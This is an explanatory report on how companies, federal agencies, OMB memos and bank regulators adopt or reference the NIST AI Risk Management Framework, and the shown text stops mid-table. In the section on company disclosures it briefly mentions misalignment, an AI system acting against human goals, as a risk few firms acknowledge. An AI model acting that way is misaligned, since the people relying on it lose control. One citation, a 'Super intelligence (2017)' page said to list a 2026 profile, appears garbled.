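# Adoption of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework by companies, federal agencies and state laws

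## What the framework asks for and what counts as adopting it

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a 42-page set of voluntary guidelines for organizations that build, buy or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce, published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. Companies cite it in their policies, federal agencies draw on it, and some state laws refer to it. Organizations may adopt as much or as little of it as they like, so one that says "we follow the NIST AI RMF" may have a full risk programme or may have done almost no work.

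Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, part of a larger defense act (Public Law 116-283). NIST's roadmap for the framework describes it as a "voluntary resource" for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. NIST does not regulate those organizations, and a company that ignores the framework breaks no federal law unless another rule requires the company to use it. NIST drafted the framework over 18 months with input from more than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The framework had to serve organizations of every size and sector, which helps explain why NIST specified outcomes and left the methods open.

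In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), risk means the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences. Organizations weigh that risk against seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be:

- valid and reliable, so that it does its intended job and keeps doing it
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
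- explainable and interpretable, so that people can tell how it reached a decision and what the output means
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics. The characteristics can conflict. For example, when data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate, which can affect how fairly it treats people. NIST offers no formula for such trade-offs and leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgment. Each organization also sets its own risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it will bear to reach its goals. But if severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says development and deployment should stop until the organization can manage the risk.

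### The four functions

The working part of the framework is the Core, which groups outcomes under four functions. Each function divides into categories, and each category into subcategories, usually a sentence or two long. The tables in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) give these totals:

| Function | What the organization does | Categories | Subcategories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | Sets policies, roles, training and accountability for AI risk | 6 | 19 |
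| Map | Establishes a system's purpose, setting, users and likely effects | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks over time | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides whether to proceed, treats risks, responds to incidents | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

Slides from NIST mention a bank that uses facial recognition when it signs up customers. The bank would normally begin with Govern, by making executives answerable for AI risk. Under Map it would write down what the system is for, which laws apply and what happens to genuine customers the system rejects. It could then make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure it would test the system, including for security, privacy, bias and accuracy in conditions close to real use. Under Manage it would rank the risks, decide whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the serious ones, record the remaining risk, and keep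 a way to switch the system off. It would repeat the work as the system and its surroundings change.

Users may choose among the framework's 72 subcategories according to their resources and needs, and NIST says explicitly that these are not a checklist. A company that applied ten of them could truthfully say that it uses the framework.

### One subcategory up close

Under GOVERN 1.6, an organization should have mechanisms for keeping an inventory of its AI systems, with resources that match its risk priorities. The Core has one sentence on this. The detail is in the Playbook, NIST's companion volume of suggestions for every subcategory. There NIST describes an inventory as an organized database that may hold system documentation, incident response plans, links to source code and the names of people to contact. It suggests policies that:

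- provide for creating and maintaining the inventory
- make a specific person or team responsible for it
- define which systems go in (preferably all of them, at a minimum the high-risk ones)
- define what the organization records about each system

A company could support a claim to meet GOVERN 1.6 with its written policy, the inventory, the name of the inventory's owner and dated records of changes. NIST says a usable inventory should let people quickly find, for example, when a particular model was last refreshed or how many models the organization has deployed. An outside assessor could ask for this information and check it against purchasing records or system logs. A policy with an empty inventory would be poor evidence, though NIST has no procedure for rejecting the claim.

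Some subcategories are harder to check from outside. Under MEASURE 2.6, an organization demonstrates that a system is safe and that its remaining risk is within the organization's tolerance. Because each organization sets its own tolerance, two firms could get the same test results from the same model and reach opposite conclusions, both consistent with the framework.

### What NIST supplies to adopters

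NIST hosts the *AI RMF Playbook* on its Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center (AIRC), a website it launched on 30 March 2023. The downloadable version is more than 200 pages long, and its suggestions are voluntary, like the framework itself. NIST planned to update the Playbook about twice a year, but the latest entry in its *Playbook Audit Log* dates from August 2023.

The AIRC also holds crosswalks and use cases. A crosswalk is a table that matches the framework's outcomes to the clauses of another standard or law, so a company already following one can see what carries over to the other. The use cases describe how particular organizations apply the framework, and newcomers can borrow from them.

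A profile adapts the framework to one sector, technology or use. An organization can write its own Current Profile of how it manages AI risk today and Target Profile of how it wants to manage it, then plan how to close the gap. NIST's most substantial profile so far is the Generative AI Profile of 26 July 2024 (NIST AI 600-1), for systems that produce text, images, code and other content. It filled a gap, because the framework's 72 subcategories mention generative models only once, as an example of a type of system. The profile identifies twelve risk areas and proposes more than 200 actions tied to the four functions, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), a comparison of three major AI governance documents.

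The reference page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists the twelve areas. Five concern what a model produces: information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; confabulation (false output delivered with confidence); dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or degrading content; and harm to information integrity. The others are data privacy, information security, intellectual property, harmful bias, environmental impacts, the arrangement of work between people and AI, and the supply chain of components from other firms.

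### Why there is no NIST certificate

The NIST framework is usually compared with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. Unlike the framework, the standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organization runs its AI work. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. Accredited bodies audit organizations against the standard and issue certificates that typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

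NIST does not offer certification for the AI RMF. Dhiman classes the framework as "voluntary guidance; no certification", and it has no pass mark or scheme for accrediting auditors. The Core mentions certifications only once, in MAP 3.4, in connection with the proficiency of people who operate AI systems. MEASURE 1.3 calls for assessment by people other than a system's front-line developers, but they can be internal experts. A "NIST AI RMF certified" seal can therefore only reflect criteria that some other body chose.

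An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not settle whether an organization has adopted the AI RMF, even with a crosswalk, a table that matches provisions of the two documents. Dhiman argues that such tables hide real differences, because ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organization's management system while the AI RMF deals with risk in context across a system's life. A row in a crosswalk may pair a requirement to have a process with an outcome about how well one model performs. The argument rests on a reading of the documents, without field tests, but the difference is clear enough in the texts.

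### Five meanings of adoption

"Adoption" can mean at least five things:

1. Naming: an organization states that it uses or supports the framework.
2. Mapping: it matches its own practices to the functions or subcategories and can produce the result.
3. Attestation: an outside assessor examines that mapping and reports on it.
4. Mandate: a government requires an agency, a contractor or a company to use the framework.
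5. Legal credit: a law gives an advantage, such as a defense in court, to those who follow the framework.

These forms of adoption don't rank from weakest to strongest. A legislature can offer legal credit to a company that no outsider has examined, and an agency under a mandate may still have wide discretion over which subcategories to apply. An organization's mapping to the framework is usually the most useful document to request when judging what it actually does, because without it an assessor has little to examine and a court would have little to weigh.

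Even a thorough mapping to the framework is evidence only about an organization's process. In 2023 NIST left it to future work to evaluate how effective the framework is, including whether it makes AI systems measurably more trustworthy. It also warned that using the framework alone would not create the accountability, culture or incentives that risk management needs.

### A text under revision

Existing mappings refer to version 1.0, which NIST is revising. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* of the framework.

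GOVERN 3 gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and both GOVERN 3.1 and MAP 1.2 refer to demographic diversity in the teams that do the work. The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in the Core's tables. The closest passage there is MEASURE 2.12, which covers the environmental impact of training and managing models. Read broadly, the order could apply to more of the Generative AI Profile, which has risk areas on information integrity and environmental impacts. Read narrowly, it would change only a few of the 72 subcategories, but any renumbering would require companies to redo their mappings.

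A slide deck by NIST (2026), dated 27 March, listed the revised framework as future work. In June, the overview on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page carried a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised". The AIRC had a similar notice in August, and NIST added that the Playbook would be revised only after the framework. NIST's AI programme page, which it updated on 30 September, does not announce a new version either.

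Websites that report a published "AI RMF 2.0" are therefore wrong, according to NIST's record through September 2026. I.S. Partners, an assessment firm that describes the recent guidance as a "significant maturation" of the framework, acknowledges that NIST has not formally released a 2.0. The headline of *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) names a version that NIST had not published, according to the article itself. Under NIST's numbering rules, a minor revision would be 1.1 and a major one 2.0, so the number will be an early sign of how much has changed. NIST had in any case planned a formal review by 2028.

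While that revision continues, NIST has started on a profile for critical infrastructure such as energy and transport. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note dated 7 April, outlines the plan. The profile would cover AI in ordinary information technology and in the control systems that run physical equipment, where operators may need AI to behave predictably and fail safely. Examples in the note include AI agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested limits and robots with fail-safe controllers. Operators would also use the profile to tell developers and suppliers what they require of an AI system.

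NIST invited operators and suppliers to join a community of interest and send in use cases, sources of confusion and gaps in existing guidance. The 30 September 2026 version of NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) topic page still lists the profile as a concept note. The note contains no outcomes or actions for an operator to map its practices to, so for now a power company can adopt only the general framework.

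## How companies adopt the framework and prove it

To adopt the AI RMF, a company has to turn the framework's outcomes into tasks for specific people. NIST doesn't prescribe an order, but a sensible one is to decide which AI systems are in scope, write a profile, map existing controls to the framework, record the gaps and give each gap an owner. The company can then claim adoption publicly or hire an outside assessor.

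Workday's *Using the AI Risk Management Framework*, a short case study on NIST's AIRC website, is one of the fuller public accounts of a company adopting the framework. Workday sells human resources and finance software used by more than 10,000 organizations. The company wrote the case study itself, and according to a note on the page, NIST "does not validate or endorse" any organization's approach.

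### From scope to owners

A company first needs to know what AI it has. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), for example, catalogues every internal and client project in one risk tool and makes an initial risk assessment before a project starts. BCG describes the tool in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a study by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and Credo AI, a governance software company. In the report, BCG does not claim to follow the AI RMF, but a tool like this could serve as the inventory under GOVERN 1.6.

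Scoping tends to miss AI that nobody registered. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, polled 681 European professionals in February 2026. According to ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit*, 87% were concerned about employees using AI without authorization, and 33% of organizations did not require staff to disclose when AI had contributed to their work. AI inside purchased software is also easy to miss. Workday wrote a questionnaire for the AI tools it buys from other developers, to compare them with its own principles and priorities.

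Companies can easily skip the profile. Workday's case study does not mention one, although the company compared its controls with the framework and planned "further alignment where needed". Without a written target, it is hard to tell whether a company left out a subcategory on purpose or overlooked it. Vague targets are common in AI governance. Among IAPP's respondents, 39% said their organization had not clearly defined its expectations for AI or had not followed them up, and 61% said the lack of tangible metrics made reporting difficult.

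Workday's privacy and data engineering team mapped the AI RMF to the company's common control framework, its existing set of internal controls. The team found controls that corresponded to the AI RMF's categories and subcategories, along with areas to refine. This kind of mapping can go wrong when a control is worded like a subcategory but serves a different purpose. For instance, a company might map its register of purchased software to GOVERN 1.6, which calls for an inventory of AI systems. The register could list a customer service product without recording that it contains a language model or when the supplier last updated the model.

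Recording a gap takes far fewer resources than closing it. In IAPP's survey, 64% of respondents called their AI governance budget insufficient and 18% called it sufficient. Workday's case study does not list the gaps the company found, so a reader can't tell how many it closed.

Workday then wrote down the responsibilities of its product, legal, privacy and responsible AI teams, and clarified the separate reporting lines for the people who build AI and the people who govern it. It also set up an AI Advisory Board, which includes its chief legal, technology and compliance officers, to approve new parts of the programme and deal with difficult cases.

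Ownership fails when the person responsible lacks the authority to act or doesn't know the procedure. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 professionals worldwide and found that 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. A company that adopts the framework would be expected to know both under the Manage function.

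### What companies claim

Workday's public statements have become stronger over time. In January 2023 its co-president, Sayan Chakraborty, called version 1.0 of the AI RMF a "major milestone", an example of adoption by naming. The case study describes mapping. On 12 June 2025 Workday (2025) announced an "independent attestation of alignment" with the framework, along with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

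Dayforce (2026), another human resources software company, announced the same pair on 10 February 2026 and called them "independent validations". In its blog post *Trustworthy AI* (2026), published the same day, the company put more weight on the work done "long before any auditor shows up".

Both companies sell software that handles employees' data, so they have a commercial reason to reassure buyers. Workday says it uses the AI RMF to show business customers that its governance is rigorous. Texas law may give companies another motive, because it offers a legal defense to those that follow the framework.

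Other companies describe substantial AI governance programmes without mentioning the AI RMF. In the seven case studies in the IAPP and Credo AI study, no company claims to follow it. Mastercard describes a council of senior leaders that reviews potentially high-risk uses. IBM describes impact assessments, controls and an AI Ethics Board. Cohere, which builds frontier AI models for businesses, says its experts contribute to guidance through NIST, but that is different from adopting the framework. The voluntary commitments Cohere names are a Canadian code, the UK Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the Seoul AI Business Pledge.

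| Company | Business | Public statement | Form of adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workday | Human resources and finance software | "benchmarked our common control framework to the AI RMF" | Mapping |
| Workday | Human resources and finance software | "independent attestation of alignment" | Attestation |
| Dayforce | Human resources software | "NIST AI RMF attestation" | Attestation |
| Mastercard | Payments | Describes risk reviews and a senior council | None claimed in its case study |
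| IBM | Technology | Describes impact assessments and an ethics board | None claimed in its case study |
| Cohere | Frontier AI models | Names other voluntary commitments | None claimed in its case study |

Mastercard, IBM and Cohere may well use the framework and say so elsewhere, but a company's size or role in drafting NIST guidance is not enough to count it as an adopter.

### Who checks the claim

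Workday's attestation came from Coalfire, a cybersecurity company. Workday said in a blog post that Coalfire evaluated its AI processes against the AI RMF, and that the audit firm Schellman certified its programme to ISO/IEC 42001. Workday said the evaluations covered fairness testing and controls for AI security and privacy.

The post leaves out most of what a buyer would need to judge the result. Workday does not say which subcategories Coalfire tested, which products it examined or whether it found exceptions. It also does not say whether Coalfire checked that controls existed on a given date or tested that they worked over several months. The second is much more demanding, but a company could truthfully call either one an attestation.

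Workday's wording makes the result sound more official than it is. The June 2025 announcement calls the two results "accreditations" and then "certifications", though NIST offers neither for the AI RMF. The blog post also says the independent parties "agree that Workday is a leader in responsible AI governance". An assessment against a framework can show whether a company's practices meet the chosen criteria, but not how the company ranks against competitors the assessor did not examine.

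Coalfire's opinion is more useful than Workday's own because Coalfire is a separate company, but Workday chose it as the assessor. ANAB, a US accreditation board, checks firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, and Schellman (2026) says it was the first firm ANAB accredited to do this. AI RMF assessors face no such check, so an attestation's value depends heavily on the assessor's reputation and on the report, if the customer can get it.

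Companies may also overestimate their readiness for an audit. *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) summarizes Schellman's survey of 525 US professionals who evaluate, deploy, secure or govern AI. While 74% believed their organization could pass an AI compliance audit, only 57% had a formal AI governance policy and 44% had incident response procedures specific to AI. If all three percentages describe the same group of respondents, at least 17% expected to pass without such a policy and at least 30% without such procedures.

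Schellman sells attestations and certificates, so it benefits when companies worry about this gap. It also claims too much in its headline, where it contrasts the 74% with the 27% who called their programmes fully mature and concludes that only the 27% are "actually" ready. Both numbers are self-assessments, and a programme could pass an audit without being fully mature.

Workday has since extended attestation from its governance programme to individual AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. On 2 June 2026, Workday (2026) launched Agent Passport, which tests agents before they go into production and monitors them afterwards. Workday ties each attestation to a public reference such as the AI RMF, the OWASP list of common security weaknesses in language model applications, or MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Cisco joined as an independent tester.

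Such tests could supply evidence for parts of the Measure function, but they couldn't show that the company using the agent has a risk tolerance, a trained person responsible for it or a process for complaints. A company that buys an agent with an AI RMF attestation still has to do most of the Govern and Map work.

### How many companies use it

The best available figure is that 33% of survey respondents cited the AI RMF as an influence on their responsible AI practices in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). By comparison, 60% cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 36% cited ISO/IEC 42001. McKinsey began the survey in December 2025. It had nearly 500 respondents in various regions, according to MUFG's *AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that reproduces material from the report.

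Someone could reasonably cite the framework as an influence even if their company had read it once and never implemented it. With about 500 respondents, each percentage would have a margin of error of roughly four points even in a random sample, so the small lead of ISO/IEC 42001 means little. Both were new entries in 2025, so neither can be compared with the year before.

The figure was lower in ISACA's European poll, where 26% of respondents cited "NIST", 45% cited the EU AI Act and another 26% followed no framework. ISACA's announcement does not include the question or specify which NIST framework respondents meant. Many of them work in cybersecurity, where NIST has a better-known framework, so some may have meant that one.

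The other large surveys don't help answer this question. In IAPP's survey, 77% of respondents said their organizations were working on AI governance, but IAPP's report with Credo AI contains no figure for the AI RMF.

| Survey | Respondents | Date | Result for the AI RMF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford HAI | Nearly 500, various regions | From December 2025 | 33% cite it as an influence |
| ISACA, Europe | 681 professionals | 6–22 February 2026 | 26% cite "NIST"; framework not specified |
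| ISACA, worldwide | More than 3,400 professionals | Published 2026 | No figure in the announcement |
| *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* | More than 670 people, 45 countries and territories | Spring 2024 | No figure |
| Schellman, in O'Bannon | 525 US professionals | Published July 2026 | No figure in the summary |

None of these results supports the often repeated claim that 40–60% of Fortune 500 companies use the AI RMF, and there is no known survey behind that range. According to Workday's case study, more than half of Fortune 500 companies use Workday's software, but buying software from a company that has adopted the framework doesn't mean the customer has adopted it too.

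### What outsiders can see

Anyone can check company disclosures, which might make them a better guide than surveys. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined what 200 of the world's largest listed companies say publicly about AI risk. They sampled the 100 largest by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, and looked for statements that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. A language model did the first coding, and people reviewed every classification.

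Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues estimate the share at 62% for the largest 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. Companies acknowledged discrimination more often than any other risk. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals or values.

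The numbers look much better in a separate count by The Conference Board and ESGAUGE. It found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclose AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023, according to BetaNews' *Most big US companies now flag AI use*. The two studies cover different companies and count different things. In the S&P 500 study, a company that warns investors that a failed AI project could hurt its reputation would count as disclosing a material risk, even if it never mentions discrimination or other harm to the public.

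Neither study measures adoption of the AI RMF. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a company can manage a risk without publishing anything about it, and their sample omits OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek because none was publicly listed. Their most useful finding for judging AI RMF claims is that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported at least one action to mitigate risk, but rarely linked it to a specific risk. For example, a company might report that it has a review committee without saying what the committee is supposed to prevent.

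Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report against a fixed set of controls and name the risk each control addresses. They mention the AI RMF's 72 subcategories as one existing catalogue. Reporting against the subcategories would make companies' claims easier to compare, but it would also push companies to treat them as a checklist, which NIST says they are not.

### Does adoption change decisions?

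Critics of frameworks like the AI RMF argue that companies can produce policies, dashboards and committee minutes while making the same decisions as before. Some survey evidence supports this. The AAA-ICDR Institute's *The AI Governance Gap* surveyed 500 senior leaders at organizations with revenues of at least $100 million. Nearly nine in ten organizations had a formal AI governance framework, but only about one in five said it worked. The survey covered governance frameworks of any kind, so it can't show whether AI RMF users do better or worse.

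Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, studied the AI RMF itself by simulating employees of a consumer lender. They gave GPT-5.5 the framework and assigned it one of four roles, ranging from enterprise executive to system owner. In each run, GPT-5.5 faced a problem with either a conventional machine learning model that scores loan risk or a language model "copilot" that helps underwriters assess loan applications.

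The three problems were a borderline loan decision with a weak justification, an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group, and underwriters gradually coming to rely too heavily on the tool. Five runs of each combination produced 120 answers, which a language model scored against a fixed rubric.

All 120 answers received full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into suitable tasks and identifying who was responsible. They differed in whether this work had what Simons and Broniatowski call governance value, meaning that it improved the organization's ability to notice a problem, make a decision or correct something.

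| Simulated role | Answers with full governance value |
| --- | --- |
| Enterprise executive | 30 of 30 |
| Line executive | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |

A system owner might notice that underwriters have started copying the copilot's reasoning into loan files. The owner can document and raise the problem but may not have the power to suspend the tool. An executive has that power but may never hear about the problem in a form that prompts a decision.

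Only 22 of the 120 answers described a plausible way to reduce risk. Of these, 17 were about the scoring model and five were about the copilot. Staff can change a scoring model's threshold or retest it for bias, but with the copilot they would have to change how underwriters read, write and exercise judgment. None of the 20 answers about overreliance on the copilot received full marks for reducing risk.

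These results are a reason to look for weak links between staff and decision-makers, but they are poor evidence of how common those weak links are in real companies. Simons and Broniatowski did not observe any real organization. Their simulated staff knew who held authority, which real employees often don't, and had no careers or budgets to protect. A language model scored the answers, and no human raters checked the scores. The strong statistical results therefore describe only the outputs of one set of prompts and one scoring procedure. The rubric also favoured senior roles, because an answer earned full marks only if it connected to someone with authority. Simons and Broniatowski caution against concluding that executives reasoned better.

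The study also had no comparison group. Every simulated employee had the AI RMF, so the experiment can't show whether the framework helped, hindered or made no difference.

The main reply to the objection that the framework is just paperwork is that a shared vocabulary is useful even before it reduces any risk. Workday calls the AI RMF "a common language" and says its product, legal, privacy and responsible AI teams used it as a reference point. A buyer could ask two suppliers for their evidence under MEASURE 2.6 and compare the answers. A board could ask which subcategories nobody is responsible for, and an auditor could check the same list a year later.

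This reply is convincing about coordination, provided the company shares its mapping. A press release saying only "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" gives a buyer nothing to compare. Saeri and colleagues offer a more ambitious precedent from climate reporting, where UK listed companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government required them to report their emissions. But those companies had to publish a measured quantity, while most AI RMF evidence describes a process.

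If its own account is right, Workday has at least changed more than its documents. Its advisory board gives staff a route to senior people who can act, which most of the simulated system owners lacked. But the case study gives no example of a product that the board stopped, delayed or altered. One such example would answer the objection better than the attestation does.

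## What federal agencies and bank supervisors do with the framework

Federal agencies don't have to use the AI RMF, but they must follow memos on AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which carries out the president's policies for running the government. Three recent OMB memos on using and buying AI don't mention the framework. Many of the practices OMB requires resemble parts of it, though, so an agency can do much of what NIST suggests without deciding to adopt the framework.

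### From the 2023 order to the current memos

The framework came closest to binding agencies in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 10.1, as the Federal Register (2023) printed it, directed OMB to require minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. Biden listed six practices derived from the AI RMF and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House paper on civil rights and AI:

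- consulting the public
- assessing data quality
- assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination
- giving notice that AI is in use
- monitoring and evaluating deployed AI
- granting human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions

OMB put the order into effect on 28 March 2024 with memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*, which set rules for how agencies use AI. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply the memo's minimum practices to AI that affected safety or rights, or stop using that AI. They could get an extension of up to a year from OMB or a waiver from their own chief AI officer.

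The AI RMF was optional under M-24-10. OMB "encouraged" agencies to add other best practices where appropriate and gave the framework as one example, alongside the Blueprint and international standards.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On 3 April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, and issued M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. In December 2025, it issued M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which covers purchases of large language models and supplements the April memos.

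| Document | Date | Status | Treatment of the AI RMF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Names it as a source of minimum practices |
| M-24-10 | March 2024 | Replaced April 2025 | Encourages its use |
| M-25-21 | April 2025 | Current rules on using AI | No mention |
| M-25-22 | April 2025 | Current rules on buying AI | No mention |
| M-26-04 | December 2025 | Expires after two years unless OMB extends it | No mention |

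### How close the required practices are to NIST's

M-25-21 has seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including patient diagnosis, identification of criminal suspects and detection of benefit fraud. Agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to document that they followed the practices. OMB does not link them to the AI RMF, but each has a close counterpart there:

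| What OMB requires | Similar outcome in the AI RMF |
| --- | --- |
| Testing before deployment | MEASURE 2.3: performance in conditions like those of real use |
| An impact assessment | MAP 5.1: likelihood and size of impacts |
| Ongoing monitoring | MEASURE 2.4: behaviour in production |
| Training and assessment of operators | MAP 3.4: operator proficiency |
| Human oversight and intervention | MAP 3.5: processes for human oversight |
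| Human review and appeals, when appropriate | MEASURE 3.3: ways to report problems and appeal outcomes |
| Feedback from users and the public, where appropriate | GOVERN 5.1: feedback from outside the team |

An agency that wanted a model to flag suspected benefit fraud would have to test it, train the investigators who read its output and, when appropriate, let claimants appeal to a person. Someone in the agency who had not helped develop the model would review the impact assessment, and a named official would sign to accept the remaining risk. The agency could organize this work under the framework's Map and Measure functions, but OMB would check the work against the seven practices.

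*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces OMB's practices mainly to the Blueprint and to a decade of work by civil society, industry and academics, so their resemblance to the NIST framework doesn't show that OMB took them from it. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10, so she knows the history firsthand but has a stake in it. Biden's order credits both the Blueprint and the NIST framework.

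OMB's practices are stricter than the framework in that an agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. They are also narrower, because they apply only to high-impact AI. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt, chief AI officers can grant waivers, and an agency can decide that a use on OMB's list is not high-impact. The agency must publish a summary of each such decision and waiver, to the extent the law allows.

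The new administration dropped some of the practices on Biden's list. M-25-21 does not separately require agencies to notify people of an adverse decision involving AI or to test for disparities between demographic groups, although the impact assessment still covers potential effects on civil rights. Friedler and Selbst say the two biggest changes are the lower priority given to bias and equity and a more explicit focus on risk regulation. They find the continuity more striking, since agencies must still meet minimum practices or stop using the AI.

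### What agencies do within these rules

An agency can still choose the AI RMF as its working method. In M-25-21, OMB encourages agencies to develop their own practices and requires them to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. These plans are a good place to check whether an agency has adopted the framework. A useful plan would name the subcategories the agency applies and the systems it applies them to.

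At least 57 federal agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, and OMB kept the position in 2025.

Recent work at four agencies shows how much federal AI governance depends on OMB's rules. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, said that AI that supports applicant evaluation or quality control before a job offer probably does not need extra scrutiny, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Yet OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening. The difference may depend on whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision or only one input. An agency using the AI RMF would map the tool's risks in either case.

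The Department of Energy (2026) wrote an acquisition letter in May 2026 on applying M-26-04 to its purchases. Its references include M-25-21, M-25-22 and NIST SP 800-59, a guide to identifying national security systems. NIST publishes guidance on many subjects, so a citation to NIST in a federal document is weak evidence that the agency uses the AI RMF.

In slides from March 2026, NIST describes an internal AI programme with an AI inventory, a catalogue of approved tools and legal review of suppliers' licences, all aligned with NIST and Commerce Department policies. The slides on this programme do not mention the AI RMF. The inventory would fit GOVERN 1.6, but federal law requires agencies to keep one anyway, so having one doesn't show that an agency chose to use the framework.

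Of the four, the Treasury has the clearest connection to the AI RMF. It released an adaptation of the framework in February 2026, but for financial companies rather than for its own systems.

NIST may influence agencies more through its testing guidance. The AI Action Plan calls for guidelines that help agencies evaluate AI systems. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation then drafted practices for automated evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, and took comments on them until 31 March 2026. Agencies need detailed testing guidance to meet OMB's testing requirement, and the AI RMF does not provide it.

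### What reaches vendors through contracts

M-25-22 extends OMB's minimum practices to vendors. It applies to solicitations issued from 30 September 2025 and to contract extensions after that date. For high-impact uses, OMB requires contracts to ensure compliance with M-25-21, and agencies should ask vendors for enough information to complete an impact assessment. Agencies must be able to test a system regularly with their own data, which the vendor should not be able to see. The memo does not cover common commercial products that include some AI, such as word processors.

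Vendors of language models have further obligations under M-26-04. Agencies must ask them for:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which often lists known risks, mitigations and test scores
- resources that help people use the product properly
- a way for users to report problem outputs

A vendor that has mapped its work to the AI RMF probably has much of this documentation ready. But OMB wants the documents so that agencies can judge "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", the two principles in a July 2025 executive order, and an AI RMF attestation would not establish that a vendor meets either one. Agencies should make the relevant terms material to the contract so that they can terminate it if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

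In M-24-10, OMB encouraged agencies to include relevant NIST standards in contracts for generative AI. M-25-22 doesn't suggest this, but it doesn't stop an agency from asking bidders for a mapping to the AI RMF. The contract would then require the vendor to follow the framework, which is otherwise voluntary.

### Two frameworks for banks

On 19 February 2026 the Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF). The Treasury partnership says more than 100 financial institutions worked on it, with input from NIST and other agencies (Taft, *AI in the Crosshairs*). The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry group, calls it "an operationalization" of the NIST framework (American Banker, *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*).

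According to KPMG, the FS AI RMF keeps NIST's functions, categories and subcategories and adds 230 control objectives, which describe what safeguards should achieve. That is an average of about three objectives for each of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories. The framework also draws on ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and US guidance on model risk, so a bank can connect the objectives to rules it already follows.

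A bank using the FS AI RMF first completes a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. The framework sorts its control objectives by stage of adoption so that institutions can scale their risk management as their use grows, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. This gives a small bank with one chatbot a starting point, which the AI RMF does not offer. If NIST renumbers the AI RMF's subcategories in the current revision, the FS AI RMF will also need updating.

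Banks have no legal duty to use the framework, but ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) predicted that it would become an important reference in bank examinations, internal audits and contract negotiations, even if no regulator formally adopted it.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a different framework in November 2026, with sixteen components grouped under six pillars. The executive summary mentions the OCC's own bulletin on model risk but not the AI RMF or the Treasury's version.

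| | FS AI RMF | OCC framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
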